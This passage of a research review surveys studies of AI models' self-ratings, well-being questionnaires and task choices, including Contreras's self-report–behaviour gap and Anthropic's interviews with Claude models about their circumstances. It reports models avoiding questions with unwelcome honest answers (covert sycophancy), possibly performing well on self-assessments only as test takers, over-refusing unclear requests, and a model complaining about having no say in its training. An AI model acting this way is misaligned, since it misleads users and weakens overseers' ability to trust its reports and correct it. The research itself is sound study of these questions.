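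| Prompt | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 178 | 170 | 210 | 161 |
| Code block | 204 | 191 | 213 | 165 |
| Mathematical symbols | 194 | 172 | 194 | 173 |
| Flower emoji | 199 | 175 | too many refusals | 183 |
| Dialogue first | 199 | 202 | 253 | 167 |
| Dislikes cats | 195 | 198 | 236 | 155 |

Asking for a code block raised Opus 4's score by 26 points, or about 0.6 points per item, while its scores on the original prompt had a standard deviation of 5. The dialogue raised Sonnet 3.7's score by 43 points, or one point per item. Opus 4 scored higher than Sonnet 4 on the original prompt but lower after the dialogue.

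The last two changes are not strictly equivalent to the original, since one introduces an emotional conversation and the other gives the model a small persona, so the code block is the cleanest test. It produced large shifts in Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but the shifts in Sonnet 3.7 and Hermes 3 were small enough to be due to chance.

Within each version of the prompt, the models' answers looked coherent. Tagliabue and Dung counted a completed questionnaire as coherent if the ratings within at least four of its six parts had a standard deviation below 2, and nearly all passed. Random answers would often fail, because random numbers from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of 2. But a model that answered 4 to every question would always pass, with a total of 168, close to Sonnet 4's original 170. The researchers acknowledge that models trained to express uncertainty may give artificially neutral answers,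 and the totals can't show how often that happened.

Opus 4 had the steadiest preferences in the building experiment, but its well-being score rose with every change of prompt. This doesn't show that choices are generally steadier than ratings, because the two experiments measured different things. The models never rated the letter topics from 1 to 7, and the building experiment didn't measure autonomy or purpose.

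### Choosing a task and then doing it

Unlike Mahajan and colleagues with their dilemmas, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues required their 20 models to act on their choices, in three experiments:

- **Short or long.** The model chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and completed it. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors.
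- **Which question.** The model chose one of two questions and answered it. There were 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 artificial "leisure" questions. To make those, the researchers let models write about anything and then had another model write questions that would prompt similar texts.
- **Which job.** The model chose between two tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work from 44 occupations, and started on it. The researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know that when they chose.

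Among tasks with equally long outputs, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, so they weren't simply avoiding long answers. Nearly all models preferred the leisure questions, which tended to be abstract and reflective, to every kind of real question. Professional and technical work ranked highest among the jobs, and real estate lowest.

The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear, which the researchers call covert sycophancy. After adjusting for other features, the average effect implies that a model would choose such a question over a similar one without an unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. However, the models themselves labelled the questions and often disagreed about the labels, so they may have been avoiding another feature of these questions.

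Like Mazeika and colleagues, the researchers found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. On the Quora questions, models that scored higher on a general capability index had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). Some cycles come from a habit of choosing by position. Without the models that had strong position habits, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for the jobs, and the latter could easily be due to chance. The evidence that coherence grows with capability is therefore much stronger for the questions than for the jobs.

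Whether these choices count as "revealed" preferences depends partly on the definition. The model was asked which question it would prefer to answer, so the first line of each response was a stated preference, although the model then had to act on it. It is also unclear whether doing a tedious task is any burden to a model. The researchers cite Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried to improve models' performance by offering outcomes the models preferred and found no reliable effect.

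The study also doesn't show whether Likert ratings are reliable, because it compares choices only with other choices and with free writing. A researcher could test this directly by having each model rate how much it wants to answer each of the same 200 questions, then checking whether it chooses the higher-rated question from each pair.

### Do models that rate themselves higher behave differently?

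Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared Likert ratings with behaviour. Earlier comparisons used human personality questionnaires, so a poor match might only have meant that human traits don't suit models. Contreras wrote items about chatbot behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models rated 240 statements from 1 to 5, 30 times each. The answers formed five groups, which Contreras treated as traits.

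To measure behaviour, Contreras had every model respond five times to each of 20 ordinary user requests. A group of 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the same five traits, and three AI judges rated all of them. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-ratings and people's ratings | Self-ratings and AI judges' ratings | People's and AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
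| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between models' self-ratings and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The individual correlations are much less certain because there were only 25 models. Even the highest-profile figure, 0.40 for verbosity, could be due to chance. Self-rated verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

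Noise in people's ratings can't explain most of the gap. Random error limits the correlation to roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability. For verbosity, the reliability was 0.31, so even perfect self-ratings would reach only about 0.56, and the observed 0.40 is about 70% of that. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.62 and the limit about 0.79, but the correlation was slightly negative. People could tell which models were guarded, but the models' own ratings didn't reflect it.

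One result suggests that ratings do match behaviour. Self-rated guardedness had a correlation of 0.39 with the number of refusal phrases in a model's responses, though this too could be chance. Contreras set the phrase count aside because people rated the models that used more of these phrases as less guarded. That was reasonable, but it means that whether ratings appear to match behaviour can depend a lot on which behaviour a researcher counts.

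The models' ratings didn't match their answers about concrete situations. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios and four possible actions, the order of the models was unrelated to their order on the ratings (an average correlation of −0.07). The ratings were very consistent by the usual standards, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for every trait, but a response style, such as a shared habit of agreeing, could also have produced that consistency. This is because Contreras decided which items to reverse by how the models' answers moved together, not by the items' wording.

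The results for responsiveness are a reason for caution about AI annotators. Models' self-ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so a developer who checked them only against AI judges might conclude that they were valid. The difference between the two correlations is only just statistically significant. The self-ratings and the AI judges' ratings may both reflect the same idea of a good assistant, an explanation Contreras describes as suggestive.

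*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with human personality traits. It compared models' self-ratings with their behaviour in five tasks, including tests of sycophancy and stereotyping. The self-ratings were stable but didn't consistently predict behaviour. Where they did, the direction of the relationship often differed from the one found in people.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a more favourable result under narrow conditions. Self-ratings predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs when the questionnaire was detailed and the model did the task in the same conversation. Ratings of broad personality traits were roughly ten times worse at predicting behaviour in the same set-up. But a model that can see its earlier ratings may act to match them, and when the task was in a separate conversation, the ratings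 no longer predicted sycophancy. The links with honesty and with a test of implicit associations hardly changed, so those ratings seem to reflect something that lasts beyond one conversation.

### Asking Claude to rate its own circumstances

At least one developer uses such ratings in its official assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes interviews about 17 aspects of the model's situation, such as its lack of long-term memory. Claude Opus 4.6 conducted about 50 interviews on each aspect. At the end of each interview, Mythos Preview rated how it felt about that aspect on a seven-point scale, and how uncertain it was.

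The model gave mildly negative ratings in 43.2% of answers, neutral ones in 20.9% and mildly positive ones in 33.8%. Only 2.1% were more extreme. Its ratings departed from neutral in most interviews, but almost always by the smallest possible step, much like those of the models that played Lithuanian employees. The average is close to neutral, which hides the model's more consistent complaints about abusive users and about having no say in its own training.

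Anthropic found that the model's ratings matched an AI judge's reading of the interviews, and that its answers on the same topic were consistent across interviews. Leading questions swayed the model somewhat, though less than they swayed older models. Anthropic also measured patterns inside the model that represent emotions. These had correlations of 0.18 to 0.46 with the emotions the judge found in the model's written answers about its circumstances. This is some evidence that the answers reflect the model's internal processing, but Anthropic warns that the same patterns appear when a model writes about a fictional character's feelings.

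Anthropic concludes that "the reliability of self-reports remains highly uncertain". It says the model may be repeating phrases from its training text, displaying feelings that training rewarded or following the framing of the question. The model raised the same concern about its training in 83% of interviews. Self-rated sentiment also jumped with Claude Opus 4.5, when Anthropic changed how it trains Claude's character, although Anthropic doesn't claim that the change caused the jump.

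Anthropic continued the practice in later assessments. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 a shortened version in June and reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had a stable and mildly positive view of its circumstances. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), suspects that the good results mainly show that Opus 5 is "the best test taker". Better ratings after new training don't show whether he is right, because training could improve a model's disposition or only its answers.

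A model's choices could help show whether its ratings reflect a disposition. Anthropic has given some Claude models a tool for ending abusive conversations. If a model's negative ratings of abusive users reflect a disposition, it should use the tool more often with those users than with rude but harmless ones, and a model that rates abusive users less negatively should use it less.

### What a mismatch could mean

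Suppose a model agrees with the statement "I would rather discuss consciousness than solve coding problems", but then chooses the coding problems. The rating may be wrong, the choice may be a response to the situation, or the model may have no stable preference. A researcher can tell these explanations apart by varying the rating format and the circumstances of the choice. Here are invented results for three models that each first rated the statement 4.5 out of 5.

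| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in three formats | 4.5, 4.4, 4.6 | 4.5, 4.4, 4.6 | 4.5, 2.9, 3.6 |
| Chooses consciousness when listed first | 15% | 88% | 90% |
| Chooses consciousness when listed second | 12% | 84% | 15% |
| Chooses consciousness when coding earns coins | 5% | 20% | 50% |

Model A's rating misdescribes what it does. The rating and the choices are both stable, but they indicate opposite preferences, as one would expect if training had shaped the model's self-description separately from its behaviour. The closest real example is guardedness in Contreras's study, because people and AI judges agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' self-ratings didn't match those judgments.

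Model B's rating is accurate, but its behaviour depends on the situation, so a researcher who tested it only with the coins would report a mismatch. Sonnet 4 behaved somewhat like this in the virtual building. A more specific item would fix this, such as "I would discuss consciousness even if coding problems earned me coins", which B should rate low.

Model C has little or no preference to measure. Its rating changes with the format, its choice changes with the order of the options, and its choices average close to 50% across the two orders. Unstable ratings alone wouldn't justify that conclusion, because a model could be bad at describing a preference that is clear from its choices.
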